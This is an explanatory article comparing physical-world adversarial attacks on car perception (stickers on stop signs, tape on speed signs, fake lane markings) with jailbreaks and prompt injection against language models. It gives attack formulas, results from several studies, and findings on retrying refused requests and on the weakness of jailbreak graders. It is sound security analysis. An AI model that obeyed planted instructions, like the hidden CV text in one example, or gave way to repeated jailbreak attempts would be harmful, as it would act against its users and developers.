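# Physical-world attacks on vehicle perception: what safety engineering learned, and whether it transfers to language models

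## How vehicle perception and language models are attacked

A physical-world attack on vehicle perception is a deliberate change to the objects or light in a road scene that makes a vehicle's machine-learning software misread it. The change may be a sticker on a sign, a poster on the asphalt or a lamp pointed at a camera. These attacks are a type of adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Researchers had found adversarial examples for spam filters by 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently worked out an effective way to compute them for neural networks, according to a survey by the US standards institute NIST (2025).

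Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, have a related weakness. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, but users keep finding wordings that get around the refusals. Vehicle engineers deal with deceptive inputs using methods such as whole-system tests, cross-checks between sensors, mathematical proofs and formal approval. Whether any of these would help a language model depends on how the two kinds of system work and fail.

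### What happens to one camera frame

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design for autonomous driving as a chain of separate modules. Each frame from the car's forward camera goes to a detector, a neural network that draws a box around each object and labels it. (A classifier, which is simpler, puts one label on a whole picture.) A tracker links the boxes from successive frames into a path for each object, which the software uses to estimate, for example, where a pedestrian is heading and how fast. Sensor fusion combines the camera's results with those of radar, a stored map and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. A prediction module forecasts where everything will be over the next several seconds, a planner picks a trajectory, and a controller turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking.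 The order varies, with some designs fusing the sensor data before detection and others merging finished lists of objects.

A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object, and an appearing attack makes it report an object that does not exist. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes examples of both. A printed pattern on a car's bonnet kept a detector from finding the car, and detectors reported obstacles at posters on the road surface that were styled to look like ordinary road. The bonnet pattern is an adversarial patch, a printed pattern of limited size that causes the error wherever the camera sees it.

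Researchers disagree about how much a fooled detector matters. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, argue that a perception error usually spreads to planning and control, which use perception's output with little human oversight and can amplify the error. *SoK* (2022), a survey of security research on driving AI, stresses, by contrast, that a weakness in one AI component is not necessarily a weakness of the whole vehicle.

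Tracking is a good test of whether errors carry through to later stages, because engineers design trackers to tolerate occasional missed detections. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) found that an attack designed only to fool the detector needed a success rate above 98% to affect the tracker at all, which no attack known at the time could achieve. They then designed an attack that took the tracker into account, and a single altered frame could be enough to move the tracked position of an existing object into or out of the car's path. Errors do therefore carry through to later stages, but mostly when an attacker has designed them to.

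Tesla's Full Self-Driving V12, released in 2024, replaced this chain of modules with one neural network that runs from camera input to the car's controls, and Nebot and Berrio Perez expect several other manufacturers to follow. Such systems are usually called "end-to-end". *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, points out that they still have internal structure, but training shapes all of it around the final driving behaviour. The change probably makes the car harder to defend, because a single network has fewer interfaces than a modular system where an engineer can insert a hand-written check, such as one that compares detected signs with the map. In that respect it is more like a language model.

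### The attack as an optimisation problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the standard mathematical statement. Write x for the image as a list of pixel values, y for its correct label, θ for the model's internal parameters and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Ordinary training adjusts θ to make L small. The attacker leaves θ alone and looks for a change δ to the picture:

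maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

S is the set of changes the attacker may make. Researchers often let each pixel change by at most 8/255 of its full range, which a person will hardly notice. To solve the problem, the attacker computes the gradient, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel one fixed step in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, a stronger method, takes many smaller steps and brings the total change back within S after each one.

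Mądry and colleagues insist that S, the set of changes an attacker is allowed to make to an input, must be defined first. Without that definition, "robust" has no definite meaning, because an attacker with no limits could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and a model that then answered "dog" would be right.

An attacker at the roadside has a harder job, since the pixels are out of reach. All he can change is an object, which the camera will then photograph from a distance and an angle that he does not choose, in whatever light there is. Perturbations computed for one fixed image usually stop working under such changes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this by putting the changes inside the optimisation. Let T be a range of viewing conditions and t one condition drawn from it at random, so that t(x′) is the altered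 object x′ as the camera would see it. For a wrong label c of the attacker's choosing, the problem becomes:

maximise the average, over t drawn from T, of log P(c | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))

The first term of the loss rewards a high probability for the wrong label. The second penalises visible difference from the original object, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. At every step, the program samples a new set of conditions, measures how the loss responds under each, and adjusts the texture to reduce the average loss. This method is called Expectation Over Transformation.

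For a 3D-printed turtle, the set of simulated conditions, T, covered distance, rotation, lighting, camera noise and the printer's colour errors, which varied from one print to the next. In 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, an image classifier labelled the turtle a rifle 82 times, another wrong object 16 times and a turtle twice. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was less successful, at 59 out of 100. The wider the range of conditions an attack must work in, the larger and more visible the change to the object generally has to be. In *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* (2017), Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues had to simulate a larger set of conditions to fool a detector than to fool a classifier. They thought this was probably because a detector processes the whole scene and uses the context around an object.

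### How a language model comes to refuse

During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and it picks up harmful material along with the rest. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual next steps. Developers first train the model on sample answers written by people. People then rank or score the model's own answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and further training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Harmlessness includes refusing dangerous requests, so refusal is a learned tendency rather than a hard-coded rule.

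Developers add two more layers, a system prompt and safeguard classifiers. The system prompt is a set of instructions, normally hidden from the user, that opens every conversation. Safeguard classifiers are separate models that screen inputs or outputs for forbidden content. NIST warns that attackers can fool the classifiers too, and that they may fail on the same inputs as the model they guard. Safety engineers would call that a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several supposedly independent safeguards at once.

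A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained or set it to refuse. Peláez-González and colleagues trace jailbreaks to gaps in training. Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, and some prompts lead the model to put helpfulness first. Preference data also cover far less ground than pre-training data, so a model may understand kinds of requests that it was never trained to refuse. And where training includes few examples of harmful requests, small variations can be enough to avoid a refusal. Developers most fear universal jailbreaks, in which one strategy works across most or all forbidden requests in a domain.

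Prompt injection is different, although people often confuse the two. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained about the confusion, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) still finds the terms "often conflated". In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The model has no firm boundary between the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's document, because both reach it as one run of tokens, and David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this vulnerability.

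Some of the confusion comes from different uses of the term "prompt injection". NIST also uses it for "direct" prompt injection, in which the user overrides the developer's instructions. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves the term for attacks by a third party who is neither the user nor the AI. That usage is more helpful here because it classifies attacks by who commits them. By that standard, a doctored road sign is closer to prompt injection than to a jailbreak, because a stranger alters the sign and the people in the car, who want the defence to work, bear the harm. A jailbreaker is the system's own user and wants the defence to fail, a situation with no exact equivalent in ordinary driving.

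### Why text is not like pixels

Treating an attack as an optimisation problem works poorly for text. An attacker can make a pixel one per cent brighter but can't change a word by such a small amount, so the gradient points towards changes that don't correspond to any real text. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the state of the field, describes the automated search for jailbreaks as extremely inefficient and often close to random. At the time of the paper, human experts still found stronger attacks on language models than algorithms did, whereas algorithms found the stronger attacks on image models.

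There is also no agreed measure of a "small" change to text. Inserting the word "not" adds only three letters but reverses a sentence's meaning. NIST cites the opposite case, in which a chatbot refused a request in plain English but complied when one term was shown in a different visual form. This changed the characters a great deal without changing the meaning.

Rando and colleagues give a reason why it would not help much for researchers to agree on a conventional distance for text, as they did for images. A limit on changes is useful for images because the right answer depends on the input. With jailbreaks, the forbidden output should never appear whatever the user typed, so the defender has to cover every possible input. "Harmful" also has no formal definition, so even a successful attack may need a human, or another language model, to recognise it as one.

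This argument seems right for jailbreaks, but the contrast with cars is easily exaggerated. An attacker who uses a patch can print anything inside its borders, rather than having to keep each pixel change below a small limit such as 8/255. A roadside attacker is limited instead by the size of the object and the places he can put it without someone taking it down. These limits are looser than the textbook limit on pixel changes, but an engineer can still describe them.

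### What the attacker knows and can do

Security researchers write such limits into a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, which means seeing all of the model's internals, to black-box access, which means at most submitting inputs and seeing the outputs. Researchers use white-box attacks mainly to test the worst case. Black-box attackers can estimate the gradient from repeated queries, typically fewer than a thousand for recent methods against image classifiers. They can also mount a transfer attack, in which they build an adversarial example on a model they have and use it against the target. Evtimov and colleagues optimised stickers to hide a stop sign from one detector, and the stickers also worked on a second, though less reliably.

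Attacks are more effective when the attacker knows the model. Mądry and colleagues trained a model to resist attacks on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, and it labelled 46% of them correctly under white-box attack and more than 64% under transfer attacks. Reporting only the second figure would overstate the model's robustness. NIST notes a long history of defences that withstood weak attacks in their original papers but failed against stronger ones, which is why evaluators now ask for adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence.

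Attackers have more options against language models. If a developer has published a model's weights, an attacker can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Rando and colleagues observe that this would be pointless with an image classifier, since anyone can retrain a classifier to be wrong. But a jailbreaker doesn't mind damaging a language model as long as it still provides the dangerous information.

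Real attackers may also be less sophisticated than the threat model allows. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which the attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation.

### Accidents and opponents

Safety engineering deals with faults and accidents, while security engineering deals with deliberate attacks. NIST makes a similar distinction when it leaves ordinary inaccuracy out of its survey of attacks. The two disciplines share many tools but estimate risk differently. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss an obstacle once in a thousand encounters. If the causes are unrelated, both miss it at the same time once in a million encounters, and a safety engineer can reasonably rely on that estimate. But an attacker looks for an object that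 both sensors miss and puts it on the road, so the estimate no longer applies.

Nebot and Berrio Perez describe how manufacturers collect data on rare situations from their fleets and train on it. This should help with odd roadworks and jaywalkers, but it helps much less against an input that someone computed to make the current model fail.

A defence may work in cars because of some feature of roads or accidents that language models lack, in which case it won't transfer. Tracking objects across frames weakens attacks aimed only at the detector, because a solid object stays in view for many frames and the attacker has to fool the detector in nearly all of them. But Jia and colleagues showed that an attacker who plans for the tracker may need to fool only one frame, so the protection is partial even in a car. A developer can try something similar with a language model by running several randomly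 altered versions of a prompt and combining the answers, a method that NIST lists among its mitigations. But all the versions come from one text that the attacker wrote, and he can search for a wording that survives the alterations, much as Athalye and colleagues searched for a texture that survives rotation. Even the partial protection would carry over only if something constrained the attacker the way the continuous motion of objects does on the road.

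## Stickers on stop signs, from the laboratory to production cars

The best-known physical-world attack used a few black and white stickers on a stop sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues arranged the stickers so that an image classifier classified the sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The press covered the result widely, usually as a warning about self-driving cars, although the experiment didn't involve any car's own software. The first published test of such attacks across several production cars came in 2024, and most of the attacks failed.

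### The 2017 experiment

The method, called RP2 (for Robust Physical Perturbations), averages over many views, like the one behind the turtle that a classifier took for a rifle:

minimise λ · ‖M·δ‖ + N + the average, over views xᵢ, of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

Here δ is the change in colour, and M is a mask that confines the change to chosen patches of the sign's surface. Tᵢ shifts and rotates the stickers to match view i. J measures how far the classifier's output f is from the label the attacker wants, y*. N is a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce, and λ sets the weight given to the size of the change. Some views were simulated and others were real photographs of signs at different distances, angles and light levels, because Eykholt and colleagues suspected that simulation alone would miss physical effects. To place the stickers, they first ran the optimisation over the whole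 sign, with a penalty that favours changing few pixels, and saw where the changes were concentrated. They made the mask look like graffiti, which drivers are used to ignoring.

No standard test for physical-world attacks existed, so the researchers proposed one with two stages. In the laboratory stage, they photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. In the field stage, they drove towards it from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph, filming with a phone, and classified every tenth frame. The stickers produced the intended wrong label in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the frames from the moving car. Against a second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, a new set of stickers succeeded in 80% of the laboratory images and 87.5% of the moving-car frames.

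These rates are high, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers had built both classifiers and had white-box access to them. They also cropped each image to the sign by hand, whereas a car must first find the sign in the scene. With a rougher, partly random crop, the rate for the intended wrong label fell to 70% on the first classifier, although it still misclassified 90% of the images in total. Some attacks also succeeded only narrowly. From 5 feet away and 15 degrees to the side, the classifier gave "speed limit 45" a score of 0.39 and "stop" 0.30.

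Eykholt and colleagues expected a real car to classify a sign by majority vote over several frames. Their attack fooled the classifier in 84.8% of frames, which would easily win such a vote, so they concluded that it would probably work in ordinary driving. That conclusion depends on cars combining frames in this way.

### Thirty tests on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested hiding attacks on four production cars, all of model year 2023 or 2024 and from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They chose the three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in the physical world: a later version of RP2 aimed at detectors instead of classifiers, SIB (from the 2019 paper *Seeing isn't Believing*), and FTE (from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2022). None of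 the original teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three attacks and checked them against the published figures. Their RP2 scored 60.5%, compared with 63.5% in the original paper. Their FTE scored almost the same as the original, and their SIB scored much higher.

The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they designed each attack on two publicly available detectors and hoped it would transfer to the cars. This produced six altered versions of each sign. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise 25 mph speed limit signs, with one car recognising both. Testing six versions for each of these five pairings of car and sign gave 30 combinations. An attack counted as a success if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver would need it.

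Two of the 30 combinations succeeded, a rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the three original papers. Both successes hid a stop sign from the same car, which missed the sign on every run. One used RP2 designed on one detector, and the other used SIB designed on the other detector. The car recognised the stop sign under the other four attacks, and it recognised every altered speed limit sign. Wang and colleagues reported the weakness to the car's manufacturer.

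The published transfer rates poorly predicted which attacks would work. FTE had the highest rate, 89.8%, and had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper, but it failed on all four cars here. RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, but worked every time in one set-up.

The experiment has limits, some of which Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They ran each combination only three times, because each run required driving past the sign and circling back, and the light would have changed over a longer session. An attack that failed all three times could still have a success rate as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The overall average is more reliable than any single result. All the runs took place on sunny afternoons on the roof of a car park, so the experiment didn't test the attacks in rain or at night.

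They also drove at only 5 mph, which probably made the attack harder. A car at that speed takes about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres before the sign, compared with under 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the camera had several times as many chances to detect the sign as it would at normal road speed. The claim that the results generalise to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023 looks generous, because that figure includes every car sold by five brands, while the tests covered only one model from each of four brands.

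### What one detection can do

While investigating the failures, Wang and colleagues found that some cars keep a sign in memory after it disappears, a feature the attack literature had not considered and which they call spatial memorisation. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, removed the sign, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the empty spot. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. Ordinary tracking software drops an object after about three seconds without a detection, but these cars kept the sign and its position until they had driven past it.

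Spatial memory changes what an attacker has to achieve. Divide the approach to the sign into m segments, each just long enough for the car to store a detection, and suppose that the attack succeeds in any one segment with probability x, independently of the others. A hiding attack must succeed in every segment, because a single correct detection puts the sign into memory:

P(hiding) = x · x · … · x = xᵐ

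An appearing attack needs only one success. It fails only if it fails in all m segments, which has probability (1 − x)ᵐ, so:

P(appearing) = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the hiding attack works 3.1% of the time and the appearing attack 96.9%. A conventional evaluation, which averages over frames, would score both at 50%. To work 90% of the time over five segments, a hiding attack needs a success rate of about 98% in each segment, while an appearing attack needs only 37%. For the same x, an appearing attack is never harder than a hiding attack, because an attack that succeeds in every segment also succeeds in at least one.

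The number of segments is m = d / (v·t), where d is the distance from which the car can detect the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time the car needs to store a detection. The success rate of real attacks varies with distance, so Wang and colleagues measured it separately for each five-metre stretch, raised each rate to a power that adjusts for the number of segments, and multiplied the results. They knew only that t was at most one second, so they averaged the final figure over a range of t values and three ordinary driving speeds.

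They then rescored the three hiding attacks under white-box conditions:

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on production cars | White-box success, averaged over frames | White-box success, allowing for spatial memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

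RP2 fell so far because it hid the sign in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, although it did so in practically every frame beyond 20 metres. SIB also included an appearing attack. Averaged over frames, the white-box hiding attack looked about three times as effective as the appearing one. With memory included, the appearing attack scored 87.6% to the hiding attack's 45.1%, and 64.2% to 12.4% when both had to transfer to other detectors.

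The formulas are a persuasive criticism of frame averages, but their exact numbers are less reliable because they assume that the segments are independent, which is doubtful. The segments share the same sign, detector and afternoon light, so an attack that works in one is more likely to work in the next. If the segments were perfectly correlated, both probabilities would equal x. With weaker positive correlation, xᵐ understates how often hiding succeeds, and 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ overstates how often appearing does. On the real cars, every set-up either always worked or never did, which looks more like strong correlation than independent draws.

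A stored detection can also come too late for the car to stop. At 30 mph a car needs roughly 13 metres of hard braking to stop, so if it first registers a stop sign 7 metres away, it will overrun the line. The dashboard will still show the sign, and the attack will be scored as a failure.

Memory cannot explain the whole gap between 51.6% and 6.67%. The one car without memory recognised the stop sign under all six attacks, and the only car that any attack fooled had memory. Part of the explanation must be that the patterns did not transfer to the manufacturers' detectors. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential major factor. They can rule out help from stored maps, because the signs were put up temporarily on a car-park roof and no map contained them.

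### From a false sign to a driving error

If appearing attacks are the easier kind, they should do better on production cars. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried one in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, which shares two authors with the four-car study. They used an image generator to design patterns that resemble logos or street art but that a detector reads as a traffic sign. They drove two production cars past the patterns ten times in each scenario, clearing the cars' memory between runs. The displays showed a 5 km/h limit or a "children crossing" sign in 97% of the runs. This fits the prediction but isn't a clean test, because the attack was new and the cars may have been different from those in the four-car study.

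A symbol appearing on the dashboard doesn't show that a car would brake, so the researchers also simulated a car that brakes for stop signs. It stopped for their pattern in all ten runs but never for three earlier patterns. They attributed this mainly to range. In a separate outdoor comparison, a detector recognised the new pattern from as far as 30 metres but one of the older ones only from about 15, where even a successful detection came too late to influence the car's decision.

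Such a simulation is called closed-loop because the car's steering and braking change what its camera records next. In an open-loop test, the software processes a fixed recording, so its decisions do not affect the next frame. Several recent closed-loop studies have found that perception errors and driving errors do not always occur together.

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked three complete driving programs in the CARLA simulator with patches placed in the scene. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three. Patches designed to steer it out of its lane fooled the neural networks, but the cars still drove correctly. Two of the programs compare the network's planned path with the next GPS point on the route and steer for the GPS point if the two differ too much. When the researchers switched that rule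 off, one program's car left its lane, but the other's steering controller still kept the error from taking the car out of its lane.

The difference between stopping and steering makes sense. A route gives the software an independent reason to reject a wrong turn but not a stop, since cars have to stop in many places. However, these attackers designed their patches against the network alone, and an adaptive attacker would also account for the GPS rule.

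*Off the Rails* (2026) shows that an attack's success rate can be a poor guide to collisions when it measures only the software's output. On one recorded drive, a patch scored 100% against four driving planners, yet the worst-hit planner's collision rate rose from 16.7% to 33.3%. A patch with a random texture also scored 100% on one planner without changing that planner's collision rate. The collision figures are all multiples of one-twelfth, so they probably come from very few scenes.

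Open-loop scores can mislead about defences as well. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), one set of extra training scenes gave a planner the lowest collision rate of any method in an open-loop adversarial test. In closed-loop driving, the same planner crashed in 38.8% of runs, slightly more than the 37.5% without the extra training. *ReasonBreak* (2026), which attacked driving models that reason in words, reports that an attack can also mask one failure by pushing an already unstable car into a different one.

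Closed-loop testing doesn't always make attacks look weaker. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) corrupted the camera images of two driving programs and left the other sensors alone. Driving scores fell by up to 99%, and even intermittent corruption caused severe failures. However, the tests used a single route of 1,130 metres, and the simulated blur, electrical interference and direct changes to the digital picture were much stronger interventions than a sticker.

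### Retrying a jailbreak

Like the appearing attacker, a jailbreaker needs only one success, an answer that gets past the model's refusals, and he can usually ask again. The developer has to succeed every time, as the hiding attacker does. If each jailbreak attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 1%, that chance is 9.6% for 10 attempts and 63% for 100.

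Attempts to jailbreak a language model aren't independent either, and assuming they are can make repetition look more or less effective than it is. Suppose a model always answers one forbidden request in a hundred and never answers the other ninety-nine. It answers 1% of the requests on the first attempt, and after 100 attempts at each, it has still answered only 1% of them. Repetition also achieves nothing if the model's settings make it give the same reply every time. But a jailbreaker can learn from refusals and change his approach, so his later attempts may be better than his first, whereas the stickers on a sign stay the same as the car approaches. A developer who runs the model on its own servers can also see the failed attempts and suspend the account, which isn't possible once the weights are public.

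Published measurements suggest that the differences in difficulty matter a lot. For a single request with a fixed p, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses an earlier finding that jailbreak success, averaged over many requests, approaches 100% much more slowly. The negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power of the number of attempts. A mixture of easy and very hard requests would produce this pattern, since the hard ones keep the average down long after the easy ones have succeeded. More attempts still raise the average success rate, but the 63% figure shouldn't be read as a forecast for a whole set of forbidden requests.

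Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured the effect of repeating harmful requests without a jailbreak. They used 50 requests, in their original wording, that Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023, had refused in the ordinary benchmark. When they collected 100 answers to each request at a common default setting for randomness, every request got at least one answer without a standard refusal phrase. They also used a stricter test, in which a second language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were, and it counted a success for 50% of the requests.

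Even the 50% should be read with some care, because repeated sampling gives the judge, as well as the model, more chances to make a mistake. By the same formula, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers will flag at least one in 63% of batches of 100 harmless answers. Nguyen and colleagues found incoherent and unrelated text among the 100 answers, and had no human labels to measure their judge's error rate.

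The number of attempts can also change which attack looks best, so a success rate published without it has limited value, much like a frame average for a stop sign. In one comparison, an attack led another by 32 percentage points but trailed it by 50 when both were limited to five answers per request. The limit may not account for the whole reversal, because the change also reduced the number of separate searches that one of the attacks ran.

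### Whether the answer is any use

An attack on a car succeeds at the system level when it makes the car do something wrong. The equivalent for a jailbreak is giving the user usable help, but many published jailbreak success rates measure something much weaker.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, began with an attack that reportedly succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time. When they tried to reproduce it, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They went on to pay five people to rate 1,361 answers, obtained from four models with 17 jailbreak methods, and compared the ratings with those of automatic graders. A grader that merely looked for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also tended to rank the methods in the wrong order, with a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking. Their own grader gives zero to a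 refusal and otherwise averages two ratings:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, its average error in either direction was close to zero.

The problem persisted in the 2026 tests by Nguyen and colleagues, where attacks using little-used languages succeeded in 96.0% of cases when measured by a search for refusal phrases, but in 2.7% when measured by the stricter judge. They read 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

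A specific and convincing answer may still be wrong, and judging a dangerous answer takes expertise that most raters lack. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round this by making models refuse harmless questions whose answers are known. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to turn down mathematics or biology questions, applied eight kinds of jailbreak, and checked the answers that came back. They define the tax as the share of the model's normal accuracy that is lost:

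tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

On mathematics problems, the worst attack had a tax of 92%, so the model answered but was nearly always wrong. The tax had no clear relation to how often an attack got past the refusals, and it was about as high for a model with 405 billion parameters as for one with 8 billion. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers reworded school mathematics problems to sound criminal, which triggered the model's existing safeguards. Two attacks got answers more than 99% of the time, and accuracy fell by up to 26% across the attacks tried.

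This should give developers only limited comfort. Attacks that heavily reworded the request made the answers worse, but some others barely affected them, and an attacker who knows this will choose one of those. The loss therefore depends on the method, and nothing in these results suggests that getting past a refusal must damage the answer.

It is unclear whether the tax is still large for the models of 2026. Nikolić and colleagues tested models released in 2024, the 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues used only small models, and there seems to be no published measurement for a current frontier model. The tax did not shrink as models got larger, which is some reason to expect it to persist. But it is a proportion of a model's accuracy, so an attacker may still get more useful answers from a strong model that loses a quarter of its accuracy than from a weak model that loses none.

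Wrong answers also weaken the comparison with the appearing attack. A car acts on a false sign by itself, whereas a jailbreaker with a hundred answers has to work out which are right. If he can check them, as with a program that either runs or doesn't, he needs only one good answer, so retrying helps. If he can't, and his project depends on ten answers, he is like the hiding attacker in that every attempt must succeed, and his chance of success falls with each answer he needs. If each answer is right 80% of the time, all ten will be right in only about 11% of cases.

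## Altered speed signs and road markings: how manufacturers answered

Most published sign attacks failed on the four production cars that Wang and colleagues tested, but three other demonstrations, published in 2019 and 2020, made commercial driver-assistance software speed the car up or steer it out of its lane. The manufacturers made four arguments in reply: a person might misread the sign too, the driver can take over, newer hardware is not affected, and maps provide a second source of information. Of these, only maps would give the car itself a way to detect an error.

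### Two inches of tape

The simplest demonstration, in McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), used a strip of black electrical tape (ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance systems). Researchers at McAfee, a security company, first designed stickers to fool their own webcam-based image classifier. They then put the stickers on a 35 mph sign in front of two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. The EyeQ3 camera system in both cars, made by the supplier Mobileye, read the sign as 85 mph.

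The researchers removed stickers to see when the attack would stop working. Their own classifier had needed four stickers in specific places, but the Mobileye camera still read the 35 sign as 85 when all that remained was about two inches of tape lengthening the middle bar of the 3. In this test the commercial product was easier to fool than the laboratory model, and someone with no expertise could have found the final attack by trial and error.

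These Teslas began accelerating towards 85 mph only after the driver tapped a lever twice to adopt the misread limit as the cruise control's set speed. McAfee found that the trick seemed to work only when the driver first engaged cruise control in this way. Stumpf (2020) reports in *Here’s What’s Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla* that the driver braked well before 85 and that the video stops at 50 mph. Stumpf also points out that the cruise control still responded to vehicles ahead, so the tape could not have sent the car into stopped traffic.

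*The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020) reports Mobileye's response that such a sign can fool human drivers too, and that the camera was built to assist a driver, not replace one. Mobileye added that autonomous vehicles would also use other sources, such as crowd-sourced maps. Tesla did not respond to Beene's questions. Both companies had told McAfee they were grateful for the research, but neither had plans to fix the existing cars.

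### Stickers that pass for a lane

A year earlier, Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese technology company Tencent, had tried to fool a Model S that had a later generation of Tesla's hardware. *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes both a hiding attack and an appearing attack on the car's lane detection. To hide a lane line, the researchers laid patches around it. The line disappeared from the car's display, but even the smallest version of the patches was so conspicuous that they expected a driver to notice it.

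Creating a false lane was much easier. On a recorded camera image, three tiny painted squares were enough. In the road test, the researchers put small stickers on the ground at an intersection. The car, which was steering itself, followed them as a continuation of its right-hand lane line into the oncoming lane. The paper doesn't give the number of runs, so it shows that the attack can work but not how reliably.

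The researchers suspected that lanes were hard to hide because Tesla had trained its network on many broken and partly covered lines. That training would help on worn roads, but it may also have made this attack easier by making the network more likely to detect a lane from a few scraps of tape.

Tesla replied that the stickers were "not a real-world concern given that a driver can easily override Autopilot", and that drivers should be prepared to do so at all times. Tencent Keen Security Lab published the full reply beside its results. The lab had also set off the automatic wipers with a pattern on a television screen, and it published Tesla's response that no driver would meet a television directly in front of the windscreen. But Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, publicly praised the group's work, as Pandaily's *Tencent Keen Security Lab Proves Tesla Autopilot Can be Tricked* (2019) reported.

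### Nine-tenths of a second

Whether a driver can override the car in time is a measurable question, and Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, built their attack around it. They targeted OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that can be installed on ordinary cars. Its lane-centring function fits a curve to each of the two lane lines and steers along their average:

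desired path = (left curve + right curve) / 2

The attack is a large grey patch, resembling a dirty road repair, whose pattern bends the detected curves to one side. Fooling the software on a single frame has almost no effect, because the software limits how fast the steering can turn. The wheel angle can change by at most 1.25 degrees before the next frame arrives, which shifts the car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres at 45 mph. The patch must therefore work on many consecutive frames, and each success moves the car and changes the camera's next view.

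Sato and colleagues dealt with this by including a model of the car's motion in the optimisation. The program calculates where the patch would make the car go, redraws the patch as it would appear to the camera from there, and adjusts the pattern to work across the whole sequence of images. With a patch 12 metres long, this method succeeded in 66% of scenarios. A version that only averaged over random views of the patch, as was done for the rifle-turtle, never succeeded at that length.

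They counted an attack as successful if the car reached the edge of its lane before an average driver could react. For a car in the middle of the lane, the distance to the edge is:

required deviation = (lane width − car width) / 2

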